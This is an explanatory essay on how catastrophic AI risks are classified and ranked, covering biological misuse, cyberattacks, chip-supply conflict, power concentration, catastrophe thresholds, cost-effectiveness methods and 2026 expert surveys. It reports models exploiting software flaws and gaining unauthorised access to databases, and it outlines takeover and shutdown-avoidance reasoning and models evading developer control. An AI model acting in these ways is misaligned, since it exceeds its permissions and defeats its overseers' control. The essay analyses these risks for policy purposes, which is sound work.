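# How catastrophic AI risks are ranked: biological misuse, conflict over chip supply, and structural risks

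## What are the main ways AI could cause a catastrophe?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence will cause, or help to cause, harm on a very large scale. People who study it usually have in mind one of a few channels. Someone might use an AI system to help make a biological weapon or attack computer networks. AI systems might escape human control. Rivalry over AI, or over the chips it runs on, might contribute to a war between great powers. AI might also let a small group gather power that nobody can take back. These channels have little in common besides their possible scale, since some involve a criminal, some a faulty machine, and some neither. Even so, anyone who divides money, staff or political attention among them has to rank them. The ranking depends partly on how they group the channels and partly on how much harm they think counts as a catastrophe.

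### Models, chips and weights

Most of the concern is about general-purpose AI, which the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. "Most capable" is hard to define in law, so legislators have used the amount of computation in training as a proxy. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) sets the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run (*California SB 53*, 2025, AGORA's copy). A fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated in this field, and the law requires a state department to review the definition every year, starting by January 2027.

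Computation on that scale requires specialised chips. Training adjusts billions of numerical parameters, or weights, through a vast amount of simple arithmetic, much of which can happen at the same time. Ordinary processors are good at doing varied tasks quickly one after another, whereas AI chips do thousands of similar calculations at once. Even a chip that carried out a million billion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to complete 10^26 operations. Ten thousand of them working together would need about four months, which is why developers build data centres full of them. Developers also need chips after training because, as Bengio and colleagues explain, they now get better answers on hard problems by letting a finished model use more computing power on each question.

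Some developers keep a trained model's weights on their own servers, where they can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Others publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and alter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of release as international and irreversible, because users can remove the safeguards fairly easily and nobody can recall the copies. The safeguard that is currently hardest to remove is filtering dangerous material out of the data before training.

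### Accidents, misuse and structure

Early discussions of AI risk mostly divided harms into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant that a person used AI unethically, most clearly when the motive was malicious. An accident meant that an AI system behaved in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argued that this division leaves out a great deal because it considers only the last step before the harm, when a person misuses the system or the system fails. The paper proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at how technology changes the incentives and competition that people face.

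Structural risk arises from how AI changes incentives, competition or power, without any one actor intending the harm or any one system failing. The First World War offers an analogy. On one prominent account, which historians still debate, Europe's interlocking railway timetables helped turn a crisis into a general war by forcing governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On this account, the railways contributed to the war even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

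In practice, the misuse, accident and structural perspectives differ in what one would change to prevent the harm. Preventing misuse means changing a malicious person's motives or access, while preventing an accident means improving an engineer's competence or caution. A structural risk would stay at roughly the same level even if one of the people involved had behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where asking what made the slope so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

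A single case can count as both an accident and a structural risk. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars struck and killed a pedestrian. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the crash a plain accident. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. The crash was therefore an accident with a structural cause, and better engineers would have removed only part of the danger. The scheme has a weakness, though, because some pressure of money or time lies behind almost every accident, and a structural category that included all of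 them would be of little use. The category is most useful for cases where replacing the people involved would have made little difference.

Newer schemes keep the three-way split under other names. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which include effects on the labour market and human autonomy. Their list has no separate heading for war between states or concentration of power, although both are central to the structural argument, so anyone using it as a starting point for a ranking would have to add them.

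### Where the channels fit

Biological misuse is the easiest channel to classify. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) describes a pathway in which a developer releases a capable model, a malicious actor uses it to help design, produce and release a biological agent, and many people die. AI contributes uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with other resources, usually the internet alone. In Chin's account, AI makes steps on a known path easier rather than opening a new path. The help could come from a language model that gives advice or from a biological design tool, a specialised model for designing biological molecules. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and infected 17 others. Investigators concluded that the sender had expert knowledge and highly sophisticated laboratory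 equipment, and the fear is that AI could make up for a lack of expertise.

Categories of AI risk can overlap. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report a Delphi study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey in several anonymous rounds, see each other's reasons and may revise their answers. The researchers list weapons and cyberattacks as one risk and AI systems with dangerous capabilities as another, and they acknowledge that AI help with a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

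A cyberattack can take place entirely on computers, so an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, could in principle conduct one with no person involved. The damage depends on the target. Stuxnet, a piece of malicious software from 2010, reportedly disabled about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, and an attack on a power grid could hurt far more people. Chin observes that cyber risks are not usually thought of as catastrophic, though at least one earlier analysis argues that they should be. Most writers classify them as misuse, but an attack that a model carries out without being asked is an accident. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) notes that models have already found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

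Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot correct. In the sudden version, one system becomes far more capable than any human and takes over. The argument for this rests on two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal, including a harmful one. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, systems with very different goals have the same reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Chin points out that the case for sudden takeover seldom includes a concrete physical route to disaster. Its proponents argue instead that disaster is the default once such a system exists. Sudden takeover is classed as an accident, although the harm would come from a system pursuing the wrong goal too competently rather than from a breakdown.

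In a more gradual version, companies and governments hand over more and more work to AI until most people have neither jobs nor much say in what happens. This doesn't require any system to disobey people, so it is closer to structural risk, and the remedies involve changing how society adopts AI more than fixing a model.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe needed their third category, structural risk, most of all to cover great-power conflict. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after a first attack. If AI made it much easier to track missiles and submarines, a state might fear losing that ability and feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive. AI would then have raised the risk of war even if the fighting itself involved no AI.

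Concentration of power is harder to classify because it can happen with or without misuse. A ruler who uses AI for surveillance and repression is misusing it. But power could also become concentrated without anyone intending it. If AI brings increasing returns to scale, the largest firms would pull ahead of the rest just by pursuing ordinary commercial advantage. A ban on abusive surveillance would address the ruler's misuse but would not stop a few firms from becoming dominant.

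### Two senses of a war over chips

One reason to count a war involving the supply of AI chips as an AI risk is that rivalry over AI could help cause it. Chin describes how a race to build AI could raise tensions until almost any incident could trigger a war. Chips matter because one country can withhold them from another through export controls, which limit sales of chips or chipmaking equipment abroad. A government that expected to fall permanently behind might take risks it would otherwise avoid.

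In the other sense, the war starts for other reasons and affects AI. The dispute over Taiwan's status is decades older than today's AI, and fighting could start for reasons unconnected with chips. It would still reshape AI development, since factories on the island make most of the world's advanced chips. Training would slow, and whoever already held the most chips would gain an advantage. The effect on safety is unclear. A shortage might give researchers and regulators more time, but governments at war might rush AI into weapons. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence whom Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote, thought that the United States would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and it was at a disadvantage "because they're operating at machine speed." That condition is much more likely to be met in wartime.

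The two senses lead to different risk estimates. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of such a war over ten years is 10%, and that it would have been 8% without any rivalry over AI. AI then accounts for two percentage points of the risk. The other eight are baseline risk, which would exist anyway and matters to AI policy only because of how the war would affect AI development. Attributing all ten points to AI would greatly exaggerate how far a better AI policy could reduce the risk of war.

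### How much harm counts as a catastrophe?

There is no agreed threshold for a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), used two thresholds in one survey, one for a global catastrophe and one for a smaller "major harm event". The Delphi study and SB 53 each have their own.

| Definition | Deaths | Money | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, global catastrophe | Over a tenth of the world's population within five years | No separate test | For AI's share, the catastrophe must be AI-related |
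| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million | More than $100 billion | Civilisation-scale intangible harm also qualifies |
| Forecasting Research Institute, major harm event | At least 50 | $100 billion | The event must be AI-driven |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage | A single incident of a listed kind |

Ten per cent of humanity is more than 800 million people, about 16 million times the death toll required for a major harm event. The financial thresholds also vary, but not in proportion to the death thresholds. If the deaths and financial losses in each definition are treated as equally bad, one death is equivalent to $100,000 in the Delphi study, about $20 million in SB 53, and $2 billion in the definition of a major harm event. Nobody proposed these figures as the value of a life, but they show that a purely financial disaster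 qualifies far more easily under some definitions than others. Saeri and colleagues warn that the different harms at each level of their scale may not be equivalent.

An AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people could meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophe, but it would rank only as "substantial" on the five-level scale from the Delphi study, which MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has published in full. "Substantial" is the middle level and covers 1 to 99 deaths. Damage of $2 billion would rank as "severe", one level below "catastrophic". The financial scale has a gap between "severe", which stops at $10 billion, and "catastrophic", which starts at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss has no obvious place.

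SB 53 sets a low numerical threshold for harm but covers only certain causes. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the harm in one of three ways. The model may give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It may, with no meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it may evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risk from information that is already public in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class of AI models that includes frontier models. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

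SB 53's definition does not cover a war over chips or a slow concentration of power, and a hacker who closely directs a model throughout an attack does not obviously fit any of its three categories. These gaps limit its use for ranking risks, but they matter less for the law's aim of gathering evidence early. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the largest must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues report that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so its definition may matter beyond California.

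Existential risk is narrower than any of these. Chin defines it as the subset of catastrophic risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the obvious case. The death of a tenth of humanity would be the worst disaster in history, but it would be existential only if the more than seven billion survivors could never recover. A permanent worldwide dictatorship might qualify with far fewer deaths. The top level of the Delphi scale covers everything from just over a million deaths to "authoritarian lock-in" and threats to humanity's existence, so an expert's rating of "catastrophic" doesn't show which of these outcomes the expert had in mind.

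## How can such different risks be compared?

An epidemic, a war and a permanent dictatorship have no natural unit of harm in common, so anyone comparing them has to choose one. Most people choose deaths, which can be counted but leave out much of what is bad about a dictatorship. Some methods include only how likely an event is and how bad it would be, while others also include how much difference extra money or staff would make.

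### Likelihood times impact

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the international standard known as ISO 31000, defines risk very broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". A note to the definition, which appears in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk*, adds that people usually express risk through its sources, the events that might follow, their consequences and their likelihood. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is more specific. In NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of that framework, risk is a composite measure of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. Neither document tells the reader to multiply the two, but multiplication is the usual way to combine them:

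risk = likelihood × impact

Many organisations put scores from 1 to 5 into this formula instead of real quantities, which works badly for catastrophes. On the Delphi study's five-level scale, the middle level stops at 99 deaths and the top level starts above a million. Scoring these levels 3 and 5 would count the top level as less than twice as severe as the middle one, even though it involves more than 10,000 times as many deaths.

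NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, except where catastrophic risks are present. In those cases, it says development and deployment should stop safely until people can manage the risks. This threshold doesn't rank catastrophic risks, so it doesn't help someone who has to choose between two of them.

### Expected harm

A single likelihood and a single impact are a poor description of most catastrophes, because the same kind of event can kill a hundred people or a hundred million. Expected harm allows for this by multiplying the probability of each possible outcome by its size and adding up the results:

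expected harm = (p₁ × h₁) + (p₂ × h₂) + (p₃ × h₃) + …

A hypothetical risk has four possible outcomes in any year: a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths, a 0.1% chance of 100,000, a 0.01% chance of 10 million and a 0.001% chance of 1 billion. These contribute 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 expected deaths a year, so the rarest outcome accounts for 90% of the total of 11,110. Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed, meaning that probability falls so slowly as severity rises that the extremes still matter. Someone who watched this risk for a century would probably see no event worse than 1,000 deaths, and might estimate the expected harm at about a thousandth of its true value.

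For some risks, scientists can estimate the probability of extreme events from smaller ones. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of asteroids in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics relates an asteroid's energy to the damage it does, so they can extrapolate to impacts larger than any on record. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers extrapolating from terrorism deaths in the same way, but concludes that the method would not work for AI because there have been too few AI deaths to fit a trend, and any trend would describe today's systems rather than the future ones that people worry about.

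### A ranking that reverses twice

The following figures are invented, and each risk has a single possible outcome to keep the arithmetic simple. For each risk, the last two columns show what the same extra budget would achieve if spent entirely on it.

| Risk | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year | Cut in risk from the extra budget | Expected deaths avoided per year |
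|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 100,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| B | 0.5% | 5 million | 25,000 | 1% | 250 |
| C | 0.02% | 1 billion | 200,000 | 0.1% | 200 |

Risk A is the most probable, followed by B and then C. The order reverses when the risks are ranked by expected deaths, with C causing 200 times as many as A. Yet the budget does the most good if it goes to A, because it would halve A and barely affect C. Two people who agree on the facts can therefore give opposite answers if one is asking which risk is greatest and the other is asking where to spend the next dollar.

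### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Funders in the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, have a standard method for deciding where the next dollar should go. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the forerunner of the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Owen Cotton-Barratt turned it into formulas in late 2014, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours adopted them. Importance is the good done by solving a given share of the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is how large a percentage increase one extra dollar represents, which is greater when current spending is small. Most of the units cancel when the three are multiplied:

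(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

In the example, suppose the extra budget is $10 million a year and A, B and C already receive the amounts in the second row below, which are also invented.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance: expected deaths avoided per 1% of the risk removed | 10 | 250 | 2,000 |
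| Current spending per year | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Tractability: % of the risk removed per 1% more spending | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neglectedness: % more spending per extra $1 million | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Expected deaths avoided per extra $1 million | 50 | 25 | 20 |

Multiplying the bottom row by ten gives the 500, 250 and 200 in the earlier table. B ranks above C because, although C is eight times as important and equally tractable, it already receives ten times as much money.

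Calculus gives the same result. Let I be the value of solving the whole problem and p(R) the share of it that total resources R would solve. One more unit of resources is worth I × p′(R), where p′ is the slope of the curve. Multiplying and dividing by R gives I × [R × p′(R)] × (1/R), and the three parts are importance, tractability and neglectedness. If each doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem, which economists call logarithmic returns, the middle term stays constant as a field grows, so all the diminishing returns come from 1/R. This is the basis for the rule of thumb in 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* that if two problems are similar in scale and one gets ten times the resources, progress on that one is roughly ten times harder.

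Logarithmic returns also limit how much tractability can vary. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) starts with a problem that has a 10% chance of being solved by one doubling of resources. A problem ten times more tractable would certainly be solved by one doubling, which is rare. A problem ten times less tractable would need about a thousand times the resources to reach the same 10%, and most soluble problems are easier than that. So someone who thinks one risk is 300 times larger than another can't easily dismiss the larger one as harder to reduce. The essay allows for exceptions, chiefly problems that nobody knows how to attack. A commenter on the essay offers Covid vaccines as a case where returns followed a different curve. Doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million could not have bought a vaccine for billions of people, but doubling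 it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a real difference. Another essay, *Against neglectedness*, argues that effective altruists give neglectedness more weight than they have justified.

Lead poisoning shows how the method works with good data. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* reports that lead kills over 1.5 million people a year, yet philanthropists were spending only $10–15 million a year on it before 2024. There was also evidence that action worked, because people's blood lead levels fell by roughly 30% when authorities in Bangladesh acted against lead in turmeric. Nobody can measure a fall in the chance of an AI catastrophe in the same way, so estimates of tractability there rely on judgement. For example, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) used a Delphi study with 24 US experts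 to find the most promising ways of making such events less likely. Coefficient Giving now gives importance significantly more weight than it used to, and tractability somewhat less because it found tractability hard to assess even a few years ahead.

The scores also depend on how broadly a problem is defined. In *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems, such as malaria, tend to score better than broad ones, such as global health. Among AI risks, this favours "AI help with making a known virus" over "AI-driven concentration of power", regardless of their merits. Because the factors vary hugely between problems, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points mean a factor of ten, and adds the scores. The totals are imprecise, so it is reasonably confident in a ranking only when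 the gap is four points or more, which is at least a hundredfold difference, and it treats a gap of three or fewer as a close call. In the invented example, A beats C by a factor of 2.5, which is less than one point and therefore a close call.

### Choices that change the order

Any ranking depends partly on decisions about what to count, such as the time horizon. Suppose A's probability stays at 1% a year while C's starts at 0.02% and doubles annually, as it might if C depended on a fast-improving technology. In the first year A is 50 times as likely as C, but over ten years the chance of A is about 10% and the chance of C about 19%. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that, all else being equal, people should prefer to work early and to work on risks that might come early, because nobody knows when each risk will have to be faced.

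The weight given to future generations can matter even more. 80,000 Hours takes a longtermist view, on which the scale of a problem depends mostly on how it affects people not yet born. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) sets out the philosophical argument, which depends on how large the future could be and whether anyone can predictably affect it. Suppose that one in ten C events would end civilisation for good and that a trillion people would otherwise live in the future. The expected loss from C then rises by 20 million lives a year, and the 0.1% cut saves 20,000 of them, far more than the 500 saved by spending on A. If each future life counts for only 1% as much as a present one, the 20,000 shrink to 200, which brings C's total to 400 and puts A ahead again. The ranking of the three risks can therefore depend on a moral judgement that evidence about AI cannot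 settle.

Analysts also have to decide whether to count the total risk or only the part that AI adds. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than it is an internet risk, since information about bioweapons is widely available online. That seems too strong if AI helps much more than a search engine does, but the baseline risk still affects the choice of remedy. Safeguards on AI models can prevent only the deaths that AI adds, while vaccines could in principle also prevent deaths that would occur without AI. It is hard to say what the risk of losing control of AI would be without any effort to reduce it. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter essay noted that companies make their systems controllable as part of normal product development, so no realistic forecast can leave out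 safety work.

When one risk causes another, the same harm can be counted twice. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that AI companies' safety policies treat each hazard separately, although a cyberattack could disable a laboratory's biosafety systems. Suppose cyberattacks cause 500 expected deaths a year, including 100 from outbreaks that begin this way, and biological risks cause 1,000, including the same 100. The total is 1,400, not 1,500. When choosing remedies, however, all 500 deaths should count toward the benefit of cyber defence, because preventing the attack also prevents the outbreak.

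### Are the probabilities good enough to multiply?

All of these calculations need probabilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a usable one for human extinction caused by AI. There are no similar past events from which to estimate it, and no reliable theory from which to deduce it, unlike for asteroid impacts. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, which varies widely. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate predictions. Experts towards the high end of their group gave a risk at least 100 times that given by superforecasters towards the low end of theirs.

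A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. That forecaster would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, yet under a common scoring rule it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the other would score better. They also argue, on political grounds, that a government should not restrict people's freedom based on numbers it cannot explain to them.

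The objection is serious, but it does not apply equally to every channel. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, and a war between states has far more precedents than a takeover by machines. The objection also gives reason to doubt confident reassurance. A reader of the essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be sure that restricting AI would be a mistake. A funder who ignores a risk in effect treats it as small. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that stated probabilities let people track who has been right about AI progress and can be used alongside scenario planning.

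One answer is to use ranges instead of single figures. Suppose C's annual probability is equally likely to be 0.002%, 0.02% or 0.2%. Spending the budget on C would then avoid 20, 200 or 2,000 expected deaths a year, compared with 500 for A. A is the better choice in two of the three cases, but C's average is 740, which puts C first. The highest guess accounts for 90% of that average. Publishing only the average would hide that the ranking depends on whether the highest guess is credible.

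Ranges do not help with a catastrophe that nobody has thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) regard this as the central limitation of current risk analysis. They propose "dark speculation", a process in which people first write and refine catastrophic scenarios, then estimate how likely and how damaging each would be. The estimates are still uncertain, but each is based on a specific scenario that others can criticise.

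Robust decision-making goes further and does not need an agreed forecast. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. Analysts test each strategy against hundreds of plausible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. Mengesha recommends the approach for AI, and notes that people who cannot agree on probabilities can still disclose how they would respond if something went wrong. The approach still requires judgement, because two planners can make different choices and both call them robust. In the example with three values for C, a cautious planner would choose A, which guarantees 500. A planner who most wants to avoid missing a large gain would choose C, because choosing A could forgo 1,500, while choosing C could forgo at most 480.

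The most practical reply is to prefer measures that would be worth having under many assumptions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor list several that would help however AI develops, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report harmful incidents. For biological risk, their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) suggests better checks on orders for synthetic DNA and tracking of dangerous materials, which both help whether or not the attacker used AI. Some of their other proposals, such as promoting open release of models, fail this test by their own account, since they might make a superintelligent system harder to control. Measures that pass the test still compete for money. A government that wants both DNA checks and better-defended power grids has to decide which gets the next $10 million, which requires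 at least a rough idea of how large each risk is.

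## Which risks do experts and forecasters put first?

Two surveys from mid-2026 give very different estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, mostly because they worded their questions differently. In one, AI experts gave a single category of AI risk a more than 20% chance of leading to catastrophe. In the other, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 1% or less, whatever the cause. The order of the risks is harder to determine because neither survey asked people to directly compare a biological attack, a war over chips and a gradual concentration of power.

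### A panel of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues at MIT and the University of Queensland published their Delphi study in June 2026. They recruited 272 experts in 37 countries and questioned them in September, October and November 2025. About four in five completed all three rounds. Most worked at universities or other research organisations, and only nine worked at frontier AI companies.

For each risk within their expertise, the experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was between 2025 and 2030. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which organisations and governments carry on as they are without new measures against AI risks, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to address those risks. The catastrophic level starts at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses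 or equivalent intangible harm.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The label "weapons and cyberattacks" means that people use AI to attack others or develop weapons. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems with abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "AI misalignment" means that AI pursues goals in conflict with human ones, and is the closest item to loss of control. "Competitive dynamics" is a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems to get ahead.

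The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Five stayed above 10% with mitigations: the top three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). Few people who work on catastrophic risk would expect environmental harm to be level with weapons and cyberattacks, as it was here. Only 34 panellists claimed expertise in environmental harm, the fewest for any risk.

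The order at the top is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralisation. These intervals overlap too much for the study to show that experts consider one more likely than the other to end in catastrophe.

Saeri and colleagues rank their top five risks by average severity on a scale from 1 to 5, and misalignment is not among them. Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks all average 3.49, followed by power centralisation at 3.47 and false information at 3.44. Misalignment has a higher chance of catastrophe than false information but a lower average, which can happen when people expect a risk to turn out either very badly or not badly at all. One panellist explained that a single superintelligent system would produce that kind of split, whereas many narrow systems with slightly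 wrong goals would cause a lot of medium-sized damage. Because averages understate risks whose main danger is at the extreme, the chance of catastrophe is a better measure for ranking catastrophic risks.

In the experts' estimates, mitigations cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half, and from power centralisation by about two-fifths. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading much into these drops as a measure of tractability. Experts may think that some risks are easier to reduce, or that work on them is already under way, or the higher figures may have had further to fall. The last explanation doesn't fit competitive dynamics well, since it started lower than dangerous capabilities and fell by about as much. The researchers also deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, so one expert may have imagined voluntary testing and another an international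 treaty. They did not ask which measures would work. They ranked the risks by perceived danger, which is only one of the three factors in the funders' method.

The panellists also picked up to three risks that worried them most from the whole list, including risks outside their expertise. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of panellists, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and then loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities, tied at 21.6%. Loss of consensus reality means that people no longer agree on basic facts because AI feeds each of them what they already believe. Overreliance on AI came eighth in this vote but twentieth by severity, perhaps because panellists were voting on subjects they knew less well, or because the severity scale didn't measure something they cared about.

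### The LEAP forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and the general public in repeated waves. Wave 9, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, asked about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasters gave separate answers for different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the median experts' chances of an AI-related catastrophe:

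| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than twelve for 2030. Optimists and pessimists agreed that this is mainly because fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity, with some expecting smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

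The same experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total for each respondent, and the median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. These shares depend on what counts as AI-related. Forecasters who gave high shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. By that reasoning, a nuclear war in which AI played some part would count, even if it would have happened without AI. The 67% is therefore probably higher than the share of the risk that AI adds.

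Forecasters considered smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave a 70% chance, and the public 35%. Assuming such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance of it coming by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. The causes they named most often were errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, ahead of transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

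LEAP also asked about harms that need not kill anyone. The Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. Without any assumption about AI, the median expert and the median superforecaster expected the number of authoritarian countries in this group to stay about the same until 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian by then, and a 5% chance that at least three would. Experts who expected more countries to become authoritarian cited better tools for surveillance, censorship and repression. Anyone who regards the end of democracy in two large countries as a catastrophe would have to rank it well above deadly catastrophes, which get only a 5% chance by 2050 in the same scenario.

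For cybercrime, experts forecast the losses reported to the FBI, which rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. With slow AI progress, the median expert expected losses of $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. With rapid progress, the median forecasts were $31 billion, $50 billion and $70 billion, and experts saw a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in 2031. Many experts thought deception would drive the increase, through faked voices and video and messages tailored to each victim.

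Most of these forecasts also depend on what governments do. The median expert and superforecaster gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Experts put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not resolve the forecast question, because the models had already been released.

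### Why one survey says 21% and the other 1%

The largest difference is the threshold for a catastrophe, which Saeri and colleagues set at a million deaths and LEAP set at more than 800 million, about a tenth of humanity. Disasters that kill a million people are not especially rare. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, counted four pandemics on that scale in the past 100 years and estimated a 22% chance of another natural one within a decade. None of the four came close to killing a tenth of humanity.

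The Delphi definition also includes a financial threshold of $100 billion, which some risks could meet without killing anyone. One panellist pointed out that if AI put a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year out of work for a year, their lost pay would reach that threshold, even in a future that was otherwise going well. News reports tend to play this down. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened with a one-in-five chance of dangerous AI capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", and mentioned the financial threshold only further down.

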